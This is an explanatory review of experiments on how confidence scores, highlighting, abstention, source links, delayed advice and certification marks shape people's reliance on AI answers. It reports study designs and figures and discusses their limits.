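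The highlighting worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 in the highlighted groups asked a meaningful follow-up question on the hard task, compared with 2 of 19 in the plain group. On the preceding easy task, 5 of 24 in the highlighted groups had done so. People who saw highlighting therefore checked more often when the answer was wrong, as a label should lead them to do.

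The conditions were very favourable, though. The researchers used a hard comparison on which the model's errors had low token probabilities, so the red marks usually landed on the mistake. They also gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first on the hard task, so anyone who asked again could get the right figure. The experiment shows that people will act on a mark that points to an error they can easily correct, but not how often token probabilities find such errors, and the researchers caution that these probabilities don't necessarily match correctness. The result also depends on a single hard comparison, and more than four in ten people who saw the marks still got it wrong.

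### Scores on words, steps and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues tested scores on harder questions, giving 192 people eight medical questions with prepared GPT-4o mini answers, half of which were wrong. The first group saw no scores. The second saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer, based on the model's stated percentage. The third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with a percentage, and the fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red. Everyone could open the links in the answer or use a search panel.

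| | No score | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Searched the internet | 34.2% | no clear change | 24.7% | no clear change |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Shading the words increased people's agreement with the AI by about six percentage points, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The shading therefore seems to have made people more compliant without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that most words in fluent text are highly probable, so an answer with a few red patches may look almost entirely reliable.

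Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so these changes cancelled out, and accuracy did not reliably differ between any of the groups. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, the same changes would have raised accuracy by about five points. A company that tested word shading on an accurate model could therefore report better decisions even though users had only become more willing to agree with it.

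By contrast, people who saw scores on reasoning steps searched the internet less and clicked fewer links than people who saw no scores, and more of them reported relying on the AI. One explained that the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". The size of the drop in link clicks is unclear because the published rates for all answers are inconsistent with the separate rates for right and wrong answers.

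People can check AI answers less often but choose better which ones to check. Those who saw step scores searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right, while people without scores showed no significant difference. The diagram may have helped those who saw it save effort on correct answers. But they still agreed with wrong answers about as often as people without scores, so any improvement in choosing what to check did not lead to better decisions.

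Several differences between the search and medical experiments could explain why accuracy rose in only one of them. The search tool marked in red the few numbers the task depended on, while the medical answers had shading on words throughout. A second query gave searchers the right figure, but the medical questions were hard to settle even with a search engine. One participant described carefully checking the medical answers online and was very confident in the results, but got only half right.

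The quality of the scores probably mattered too. Villavicencio and colleagues did not pick answers with good scores, because they wanted to reflect the overconfidence of current methods. They also balanced the questions by correctness and by degree of uncertainty. If wrong answers were therefore no more likely than right ones to have high uncertainty, no reader could have used the scores to improve accuracy.

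The three displays differed in source and design as well as level of detail, so the experiment can't show that detail alone caused the effects. It does show that finer scores don't always make people more careful. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, however, highlighting led people to follow less of the AI's advice on logical reasoning questions.

### When people and AI fail on the same cases

Before chatbots became common, researchers had found that a calibrated confidence score can guide people's reliance on an AI without improving their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to guess from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant made 40 guesses and could switch to the AI's prediction each time. Half the participants also saw a calibrated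 score, expressed as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

People who saw the AI's confidence score switched to its answer much more often when the score was above 80%, while people who saw no score relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. Those who saw the score understood it and used it sensibly, but their final answers were no more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between human and AI errors. On average, the participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. When the AI was confident, the case was usually easy, so people already agreed with it and had little reason to switch. When the AI was unsure, the score correctly signaled doubt, but people found the case hard too, and their own guess was no better than the AI's.

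The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding the person's marital status from the AI. This made little difference, perhaps because the AI was 83% accurate without it and 84% accurate with it. A fairer test would give people knowledge that matters where the AI is weak.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems, using questions written so that people and AI would have different strengths. Each human team gave an answer, saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. The combined teams did better than either people or AI alone.

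The scores contributed little to this success. When people and AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose an answer was about as accurate as chance. In one case, teams had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%, so a team that chose the more confident answer would have lost the points.

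Gor and colleagues attribute the problem to poor calibration, but even a calibrated score can fail when people and AI disagree. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers with a score of 90%, and 90 are right. An expert independently reaches the same answer in 80 of those 90 cases, and in one of the 10 the AI gets wrong. That leaves 19 disagreements, and the AI is right in only 10 of them, or 53%. The 90% score is accurate across the 100 answers, but it doesn't show how likely the AI is to be right when the two disagree, which is what the expert needs to know.

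### Stated confidence and observed accuracy

People also judge an AI by its record. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) had people predict whether speed daters wanted to see their date again. Each person made 20 predictions with an AI's help, learned how it had performed, and made 20 more. Rechkemmer and Yin varied how confident the AI was, how accurate they said it was, and how accurate it turned out to be.

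Higher confidence scores made people think the AI's predictions were more likely to be correct, but did not reliably make them follow those predictions or report more trust in the AI. The accuracy figures affected all of these measures, and once people had seen results for themselves, the accuracy they observed generally had the largest effect on whether they followed the AI. In one analysis in Rechkemmer and Yin's supplement, confidence accounted for about 11% of the variation in people's beliefs about the predictions but less than 1% of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Stated accuracy did affect agreement and switching, but it also accounted for less than 1% of the variation in them.

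This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose participants did follow the scores, but the experiments' designs may explain the difference. In the income experiment, each person saw scores from 50% to 100% and could compare cases. In the dating experiment, the AI's general level of confidence differed between groups, so the people who saw high scores had no low ones to compare them with. Scores may influence behaviour mainly when users see them vary from case to case.

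Relying on a track record is reasonable, but over only 20 cases, an AI that is right 70% of the time will often appear to be right 60% or 80% of the time. Rechkemmer and Yin consider the weight that people gave to this short record potentially irrational. The quiz players used a record more successfully. They could silence an AI teammate that kept answering too early, and its recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether they did. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing this than they would have by leaving the AI on.

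Explaining an accuracy figure better may not do much to improve how people rely on an AI system. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could make such a figure easier to understand, but that this did not necessarily lead to better reliance.

### Miscalibrated scores

A confidence score that is always high doesn't help people tell which outputs are likely to be correct. *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* reports an experiment in which 130 people monitored a system that sorted images. They performed better when the system's confidence was closer to its accuracy than when its confidence was high regardless of accuracy.

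Correcting a milder calibration error may have little effect on people's decisions. Nizri and colleagues showed people forecasts of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In a second task, people saw forecasts of loan repayment and decided whether to approve the loans. The forecasts came from a neural network, a calibrated version of it, or versions with a further adjustment. Calibration alone did not align people's decisions more closely with the forecasts. The original network was off by only 6 to 9 points on average, so calibration had little to correct.

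The further adjustment came from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks. It holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

Nizri and colleagues used γ = 0.71 for Americans. At that value, people respond to a stated 90% as though it were about 79% and to a stated 10% as though it were about 17%. The researchers therefore displayed about 90% when the real probability was 80%, expecting people to treat it as 80%. People's decisions then followed the forecasts significantly more closely than with any other version, though people did not report trusting the system more.

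Agreeing more closely with the forecast doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. Whether to cancel a picnic at a 40% chance of rain, for example, depends on how bad it would be to get rained on compared with cancelling. The method also deliberately displays inaccurate figures, which would mislead anyone who compares them with what happens or passes them on to a colleague.

Nizri and colleagues describe experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI's stated confidence was too high. This makes sense if people were ignoring good advice. But like a uniform warning, an exaggerated score pushes people in one direction, so it helps only while they rely on the AI too little.

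In a study by Poelitz and colleagues, 210 people judged whether an AI had placed the intended puzzle piece, usually without seeing the board. With the AI's ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of wrong placements. When the messages described the piece precisely and the researchers added an expression of doubt to wrong placements, people accepted only 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of right ones.

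The researchers could do this because they knew which placements were wrong. In another version, they placed the doubts according to the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors barely better than chance. People deferred to these doubts too, but did not make better decisions. The researchers conclude that such a signal can do more harm than good.

### Prediction sets and intervals

A system can also express uncertainty by giving several possible answers. Bellotti and Zhao describe a patient who may have one of four diseases, A, B, C or D. An ordinary system might name B with a probability of 75%. A system that produces prediction sets might instead list B and D at a confidence level of 95%, so the doctor can order tests to distinguish between them. A set with one disease indicates little uncertainty, while a set with all four does not narrow the diagnosis.

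The usual method, conformal prediction, works with almost any model. Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients whose diseases are known and who were not used to train the model:

1. For each past patient, the developer records the probability that the model gave to the disease the patient really had.
2. The developer sorts these 99 numbers and takes the fifth lowest as a threshold. Suppose it is 0.12.
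3. For a new patient, the system lists every disease with a probability of at least 0.12. If the model gives B 0.70, D 0.20, A 0.07 and C 0.03, the set contains B and D.

If the new patient is like the past ones, the number for the patient's real disease is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set misses the disease only if that number is among the lowest five, which happens 5% of the time. The 5% rate holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

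The guarantee covers the average over many patients, not each patient, so the list could be right 99% of the time for a common disease and far less often for a rare one. It also fails if new patients differ from the old ones, for example after a hospital opens a new department. A 95% hit rate does not measure whether a doctor will choose the right disease from the list. Bellotti and Zhao explain the mathematics and the possible benefits but do not test the sets on users.

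For a quantity, such as the number of nurses a ward will need, the equivalent of a confidence score is a range of values called a prediction interval. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested intervals with 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. They used a prototype that forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. In one version, a shaded band around each forecast showed a 95% interval, and a button opened an explanation that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

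Many of the staff misread the bands. When asked which days needed action, they scored 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed days and wrongly chosen ones. When asked which days had the least or most certain forecasts, they scored between 0.31 and 0.38. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 out of 7 without the bands to 3.94 with them. Confidence was 4.44 with a third version, which also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out, and this was not clearly different from either of the other ratings.

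Lower confidence can be a good result if a forecast is uncertain. But people who couldn't tell which days were uncertain had no way to doubt the forecasts for those days more than the others. The study was small, the researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the tasks, and they did not measure whether the resulting schedules were better or worse. The result is still a useful warning, because experienced professionals were working on a familiar kind of problem and a short explanation was not enough.

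### Percentages that change unrelated judgements

A percentage can also influence decisions it wasn't meant to inform. In an online experiment, Du, Liu and Xian (2026, *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*) asked 214 university teachers to mark the same student paper. Each teacher first saw a report from an invented AI-detection program, which gave the paper's "AI content" as either 7% or 87%. Half of the reports also showed four conventional sentences in red, with a prompt to review them.

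| Report | Mean mark out of 100 | Logical structure (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, no highlighting | 73.3 | 4.49 |
| 7%, with highlighting | 71.9 | 4.37 |
| 87%, no highlighting | 60.6 | 3.53 |
| 87%, with highlighting | 51.6 | 2.89 |

The higher percentage lowered the mark by about 13 points without highlighting and about 20 with it. Highlighting sentences in red made little difference to the mark when the percentage was low, so teachers seem to have treated it as evidence for a suspicion they already had from the percentage. Teachers who saw the higher percentage were also more inclined to require revisions or ask the student to explain how they wrote the paper.

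Some of the drop in ratings could be deliberate. A teacher who believes a student did not write a paper may have good reason to mark it down, especially for originality. But ratings for logical structure also fell, and who wrote an argument doesn't affect how well it is organised. Only 16 of the 214 teachers had used detection tools before, and a figure such as "87% AI content" could mean either the share of the text written by AI or the probability that AI was involved.

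The experiment used one paper and two extreme percentages, and no group graded the paper without a report, so it can't show how much the high figure lowered grades and how much the low one raised them. The teachers were also in a worse position than the people using the search tool, because they had no drafts to inspect and no student to question. They could see which sentences were marked in red but had no way to find out who wrote them.

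### When a score can help

A confidence score can improve decisions if it is calibrated, if the user understands it, and if the user can do better than the AI when the score is low. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, 60 with a score of 90% and 40 with a score of 55%, and both scores are accurate. A user who always follows the AI gets 76 right. A user who follows it only on the 60 high-scoring answers gets 54 of those right, and has to get more than 22 of the other 40 right to do better overall.

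| What the user does about the 40 low scores | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Follows the AI anyway | 76 |
| Uses own judgement, right 50% of the time | 74 |
| Uses own judgement, right 70% of the time | 82 |
| Looks up the answer, right 95% of the time | 92 |

The gain from acting on the score is the number of low-scoring answers multiplied by the difference between the user's accuracy and the AI's on those questions. For the second user in the table, the difference is negative, so acting on the score lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' participants were in much the same position.

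If the score is overconfident and shows 85% for the 40 doubtful answers, even a user who could look them up has little reason to, and the total stays at 76. The same happens if the user doesn't realise that 55% is low. When the score is accurate and the user understands it, the user gains most by looking up the doubtful answers rather than relying on their own unaided opinion. Looking up all 100 answers would get 95 right, only three more than looking up the 40 with low scores, and would take 60 more checks.

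## Withholding answers and making people check

Users can ignore any label, but some measures depend less on users' attention. A system can decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, and an interface can make checking easier or delay the AI's advice until people have thought for themselves.

### What abstention gives up

Abstention means that a system declines to answer or advise in some cases. Users cannot follow a wrong answer they never see, so abstention works even on those who would have missed a warning, but it also withholds right answers.

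Suppose again that an AI gives 60 answers with a score of 90% and 40 with a score of 55%, and that the scores are accurate. If it abstains on those 40, the accuracy of its remaining answers is 90% instead of 76%, but it withholds 22 right answers along with 18 wrong ones. Someone who can answer 70% of the withheld questions unaided gets six more right than they would by following the AI, while someone who can answer only 30% gets ten fewer. Abstention therefore does the most harm to people who are least able to answer the questions themselves. If the AI instead showed the low score beside each answer, people who understood the score could decide whether to rely on the answer.

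### Abstention and later advice

When an AI abstains on some questions, people may also treat the advice it does give differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's message and could then change their minds. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

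One group's AI advised on every decision. The other group read that their AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and on two of the eight decisions they saw the message "No advice available." On the last two decisions, both groups' AI recommended a good option the participant had not chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

The analysis covered 455 people. The 115 who rated their own financial skills most highly counted as experts.

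| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who accepted the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others who accepted the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden reported by self-rated experts (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden reported by others (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Abstention affected acceptance differently in the two groups (p = 0.016), although the drop in one group was not significant by itself. The effect varied with how skilled people thought they were, but not detectably with their accuracy before seeing any advice.

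The researchers chose at random which decisions went without advice. A real system would abstain for a reason, such as low confidence, and people might respond to that reason. All the advice in both groups was sound, so abstention could not make people more receptive by removing errors. This design isolates the effect of a selective adviser, but it leaves out bad advice, which matters most for over-reliance. The experiment therefore can't show whether the experts became more discerning or just more compliant. Self-rated experts did seem to get more answers right when the AI sometimes abstained, but accepting advice in this experiment could never make an answer worse.

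Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance rather than raised it. Among self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance was similar in the two groups before the AI withheld any advice (60.6% with the abstaining AI and 56.7% with the other). Afterwards it was 67.2% with the abstaining AI and 41.4% with the other. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constant advice tires experts because they have to weigh each recommendation against their own view. The experts' reports of lower burden fit this explanation, but in their own analysis the researchers attribute only about 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points of increase to lower burden.

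Another possible cause is the advice the comparison group received instead of silence. On two decisions, their AI recommended the other good option even to people who had already chosen a good one, and experts may have lost patience with these needless corrections. Experts the AI had disagreed with more often did not accept less advice later, which counts against this explanation, but there were so few experts that this check could easily have missed an effect.

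### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People can abstain too, and they seem to do so much less when an AI offers them an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that a language model was likely to invent, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

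In three of the experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. The table shows the share of questions that people declined.

| How people got the AI's advice | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, from a live model | 36% | 6% | – | – |
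| On request, from stored answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| On request, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| On request, with reminders of the payment | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Automatically, with reminders of the payment | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without payment, people who had the AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people who didn't. The AI's answers therefore replaced some right answers as well as admissions of ignorance. People with the AI were also much more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without it.

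Payment helped a little. It led people to request the AI's advice less often, raised their share of right answers by five to seven percentage points, and raised the share of questions they declined by no more than six points. Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if someone is more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models that guess. In the experiment with reminders and advice on request, the published averages imply that paid participants with the AI lost about $0.36 over six questions, while those without it lost about $0.03.

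Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to the AI, because its advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who expects an AI to be good at film trivia has reason to answer instead of declining. The experiments show that people are very vulnerable to an AI's errors when they have no sign that it is weak on a subject, which is the problem that labels and abstention are meant to solve. None of the groups had an AI that sometimes declined or hedged, so it is uncertain whether declining or hedging would have restored people's own doubt. The researchers also didn't test an AI that was usually right. With such an AI, fewer "I don't know" answers from participants might be an improvement.

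### Source links

Abstaining prevents only the errors that a system can predict, so users need a way to check for the rest. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, features that made checking easier worked more reliably than general warnings. Source links are the most familiar example of such features.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them a fictional AI's answer to each. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each answer came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three real, relevant web pages. Participants could open the links but not run their own searches.

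| | Answer only | With links | With explanation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Minutes spent when the AI was right | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| Minutes spent when the AI was wrong | 0.89 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.44 |

Links made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. Explanations made them agree more with both. When answers came without links or explanations, people agreed with the wrong ones more than the right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

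Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the last two columns better reflect everyday use. In those columns, adding links reduced agreement with wrong answers by about six points and barely changed agreement with right ones.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. People spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a link, compared with 1.08 minutes when links were offered but they opened none. When the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 37.0% of the time after opening a link and 24.2% of the time otherwise. People chose whether to click, so the links may not have caused all of that difference. Even after opening a link, people gave the AI's wrong answer more than half the time.

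Checking 100 answers at about one extra minute each would take more than an hour and a half. If the AI were right 95% of the time, checking could correct at most five of them.

Few people seem willing to make this effort. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which people clicked on references or hovered over them less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. By contrast, 94.7% of the 1,000 American AI users surveyed by Warren, Eser and colleagues in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) said they verify chatbot answers sometimes but not always. One of the study's eight interviewees said they would probably skip the links in a rush.

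People who don't click a link can still take it as a sign of credibility. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers even when the citations were random. Trust was lower among people who checked them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), an experiment with 4,927 American adults, found that valid and invalid links raised trust in AI search results by the same amount. The benefit that Kim and colleagues found therefore depends on links that lead to good evidence, which a company would have to ensure.

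### Descriptions of where a system fails

A user who knows where an AI tends to fail can reserve checks for those cases. But the experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) gives weaker support for telling users about these weaknesses than Blanchard and colleagues' summary suggests.

Just over 200 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's answers, and some saw the answers with a description, shown only on difficult cases, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases in one difficult group and one of five in another. The difficult groups included very short reviews and two similar species of woodpecker.

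People who saw the descriptions judged the reviews and the birds significantly more accurately than people who worked alone, but not the satellite images. On all three tasks, their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people who saw only the AI's answers. The descriptions clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the six difficult groups, the woodpeckers. Some of the gain over working alone came from ordinary cases, where the AI was mostly right and people followed its answers. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions encouraged this, perhaps because a case without a warning seemed safe. With about 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

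The review task shows how hard it can be to act on a description. Each review was either genuine or fake, so people told that the AI was right 20% of the time could have been right 80% of the time by giving the opposite answer. Yet they did no better on these reviews than people who saw no description. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants did not know whether to override an AI that was probably wrong. In the woodpecker task, by contrast, participants could check the AI's answer by looking at the picture again.

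These conditions were also easier than those a chatbot user faces. The description appeared beside each case it applied to, so participants didn't have to remember it or decide whether it was relevant. The researchers knew the AI's error rates because they had set them, whereas a company would have to discover its system's.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that delay the AI's advice. One required people to decide before seeing the advice and then let them revise, another showed the advice only if people clicked a button, and a third made people wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think for themselves.

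The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Two ordinary designs showed its advice and an explanation immediately, and one also gave the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was unsure.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
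|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance without improving overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that people's success rate when the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. On the complete decision, including the replacement, the reduction in over-reliance was small and not significant.

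Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs for these comparisons and found no significant differences among them. The experiment therefore can't show that making people judge first works better than making them wait 30 seconds. Other evidence is no stronger. Predicting first brought no clear gain in the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. When Bo and colleagues withheld the AI's final answer, people followed less of its helpful advice too.

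Delay also makes a system less pleasant to use. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Among people who enjoy demanding thought, over-reliance in picking the ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, but that drop was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using such designs only for the few decisions they are likely to improve, but software would then have to predict which decisions those are.

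### Different support for different tasks

One kind of support may not suit every task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave students visual puzzles or logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, along with AI answers that were right six times out of ten. They tested each kind of support with 20 participants.

People working alone got 24.6% of the visual puzzles right. With the AI's answers, they got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and adding explanations, heatmaps or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference. On the logic questions, the type of support made a large difference.

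| | Answer only | With probabilities | With an expert's explanation | With the AI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 55.0% | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Right overall | 48.5% | 47.0% | 55.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group with the AI's own explanations did better than the AI alone. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations increase agreement with wrong answers. One likely reason is that readers can check an argument about a logic question using only what is on the page, whereas an explanation of an obscure fact just gives them more claims to accept. Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations of the puzzles are also hard to check, because people have to translate the words back into shapes and positions.

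On the logic questions, GPT-5 also often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the experiment compared good explanations with a misleading label. The tasks also used different models, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these influences.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated what the score on the visual puzzles would have been if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its most probable option was well ahead of the next, and kept the participant's answer otherwise. The result was 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for participants who saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves. Unlike abstention, which withholds the AI's answer, this method takes the decision away from the person when the AI is confident. The 69.5% was calculated from answers people had already given, and nobody has tested how they would react to losing the decision.

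### Comparisons with plain labels

The best evidence that withholding answers or making people check them works better than a label comes from experiments that randomly assign people to a label or to one of these measures. Few of the experiments in this section do this, and some of those few measure only attitudes.

| Measure | Comparison with a label in the same experiment |
|---|---|
| Abstention | None |
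| Payment for accuracy | None |
| Source links | Trust and other perceptions only |
| Descriptions of weak spots | None, only with the AI's answers alone |
| First judgement, button or delay | Yes, but pooled, and with a label in only one of the two ordinary designs |
| Explanations | Yes, with probabilities |

Li and Aral's study of source links also included a group that saw coloured highlighting showing how certain the AI was. Links raised trust and clicking, while highlighting lowered both. Highlighting lowered trust even when it marked confident passages as well as doubtful ones. Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share the results, not whether people acted on them.

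Warren and colleagues made a similar comparison with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, a combination of these cues or no cue. People initially trusted answers with source icons slightly more than answers with percentages, but no indicator reliably changed how accurate they thought the answer was.

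The confidence level shown did have a small effect. People rated answers marked as high confidence 0.15 points more accurate, on a five-point scale, than answers marked as low confidence. They also rated right answers higher than wrong ones by almost the same amount. A misplaced confidence label could therefore cancel out people's slight ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

In the pooled comparison by Buçinca and colleagues, adding a confidence figure to an explanation had no significant effect. Delaying the advice reduced over-reliance on one of two measures but didn't raise overall accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that a forcing design, such as this delay, can reduce over-reliance when a label does not.

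Other comparisons can only be made across studies, and they don't clearly favour the more burdensome measures. Adding links to bare answers raised accuracy by 10 percentage points when the AI was wrong. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges raised it by about 15 points. But the people who saw hedges could search the internet, while those who saw links could open only three pages, and the questions were different. The hedges may have done better because people had more ways to check. Labels can also discourage checking, as scores on reasoning steps did in a study by Villavicencio and colleagues.

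## How users respond to certification marks

Checking every answer takes time, and few users could test a whole AI system themselves. A certification mark can spare them that testing by showing that the system, or the company behind it, has passed an examination by an organisation they trust.

### Certification as a signal

The seller of an AI system usually knows much more about its quality than the buyer does. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Life Gives You AI* that buyers who have no way to close this gap may pay only what an average system is worth, which can drive companies with good but expensive systems out of the market. Average quality then falls, and the price falls with it. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after the slang for a defective used car.

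Signalling theory studies how the better-informed side can prove its quality by its actions, such as submitting to an audit. The audit is informative only if bad systems find it hard to pass. Suppose that certification costs a company *c*, that the mark is worth *B* in extra sales, and that a good system passes with probability *g* and a bad one with probability *b*. Only companies with good systems gain by applying if

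*bB* < *c* < *gB*.

If the mark is worth €1 million to a company, and good systems pass the test 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, an application cost between €100,000 and €900,000 will deter companies with bad systems but not those with good ones. But if large customers start to require the mark and its value rises to €20 million, companies with bad systems will also apply unless the cost exceeds €2 million, and if they do, the mark is only as informative as the test.

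How much a user should infer from a mark also depends on how common bad systems are. If their share of the market is *λ*, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a marked system is good:

(1 − *λ*)*g* / ((1 − *λ*)*g* + *λb*).

Erlei and colleagues based an experiment on this formula. All the good systems and one in three bad ones had a favourable mark. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, while the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

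| Share of bad systems | Chance that a marked system is good | Accuracy of a system picked at random | Accuracy of a marked system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 68% | 81% |
| 60% | 67% | 45% | 65% |
| 90% | 25% | 23% | 34% |

In the middle row, the mark makes AI worth using, because a marked system beats the user's own 55% and a randomly chosen one does not. In the bottom row, the mark still more than doubles the chance of getting a good system, from 10% to 25%, but the user would do better without any AI system.

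Users also have to trust the certifier, whose income may depend on the companies it judges. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* analyses a single certifier that sellers approach for a mark. A reputation for accuracy attracts sellers of good products but can put off sellers of bad ones, so the certifier may profit from being less accurate. A competitor weakens this incentive if each seller uses only one certifier, but can strengthen it if sellers collect several marks.

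### What a mark covers

A certification mark describes a system or a company as a whole, so it looks the same beside right and wrong answers. It may help people choose a system or decide how much to rely on it in general, but it can't help them work out which of the system's answers to reject.

Many marks don't cover accuracy. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) examines the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation developed for digital services. The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. "Reliability" here includes keeping the service running, which a chatbot could do while giving wrong answers.

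The researchers interviewed 12 lay people about using this label for AI. One wanted a criterion showing that a system had been right 99% of the time rather than 80%, and some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Eleven of the 12 had roughly the right idea of what the existing "security" criterion covered, but only two did for "fair user interaction".

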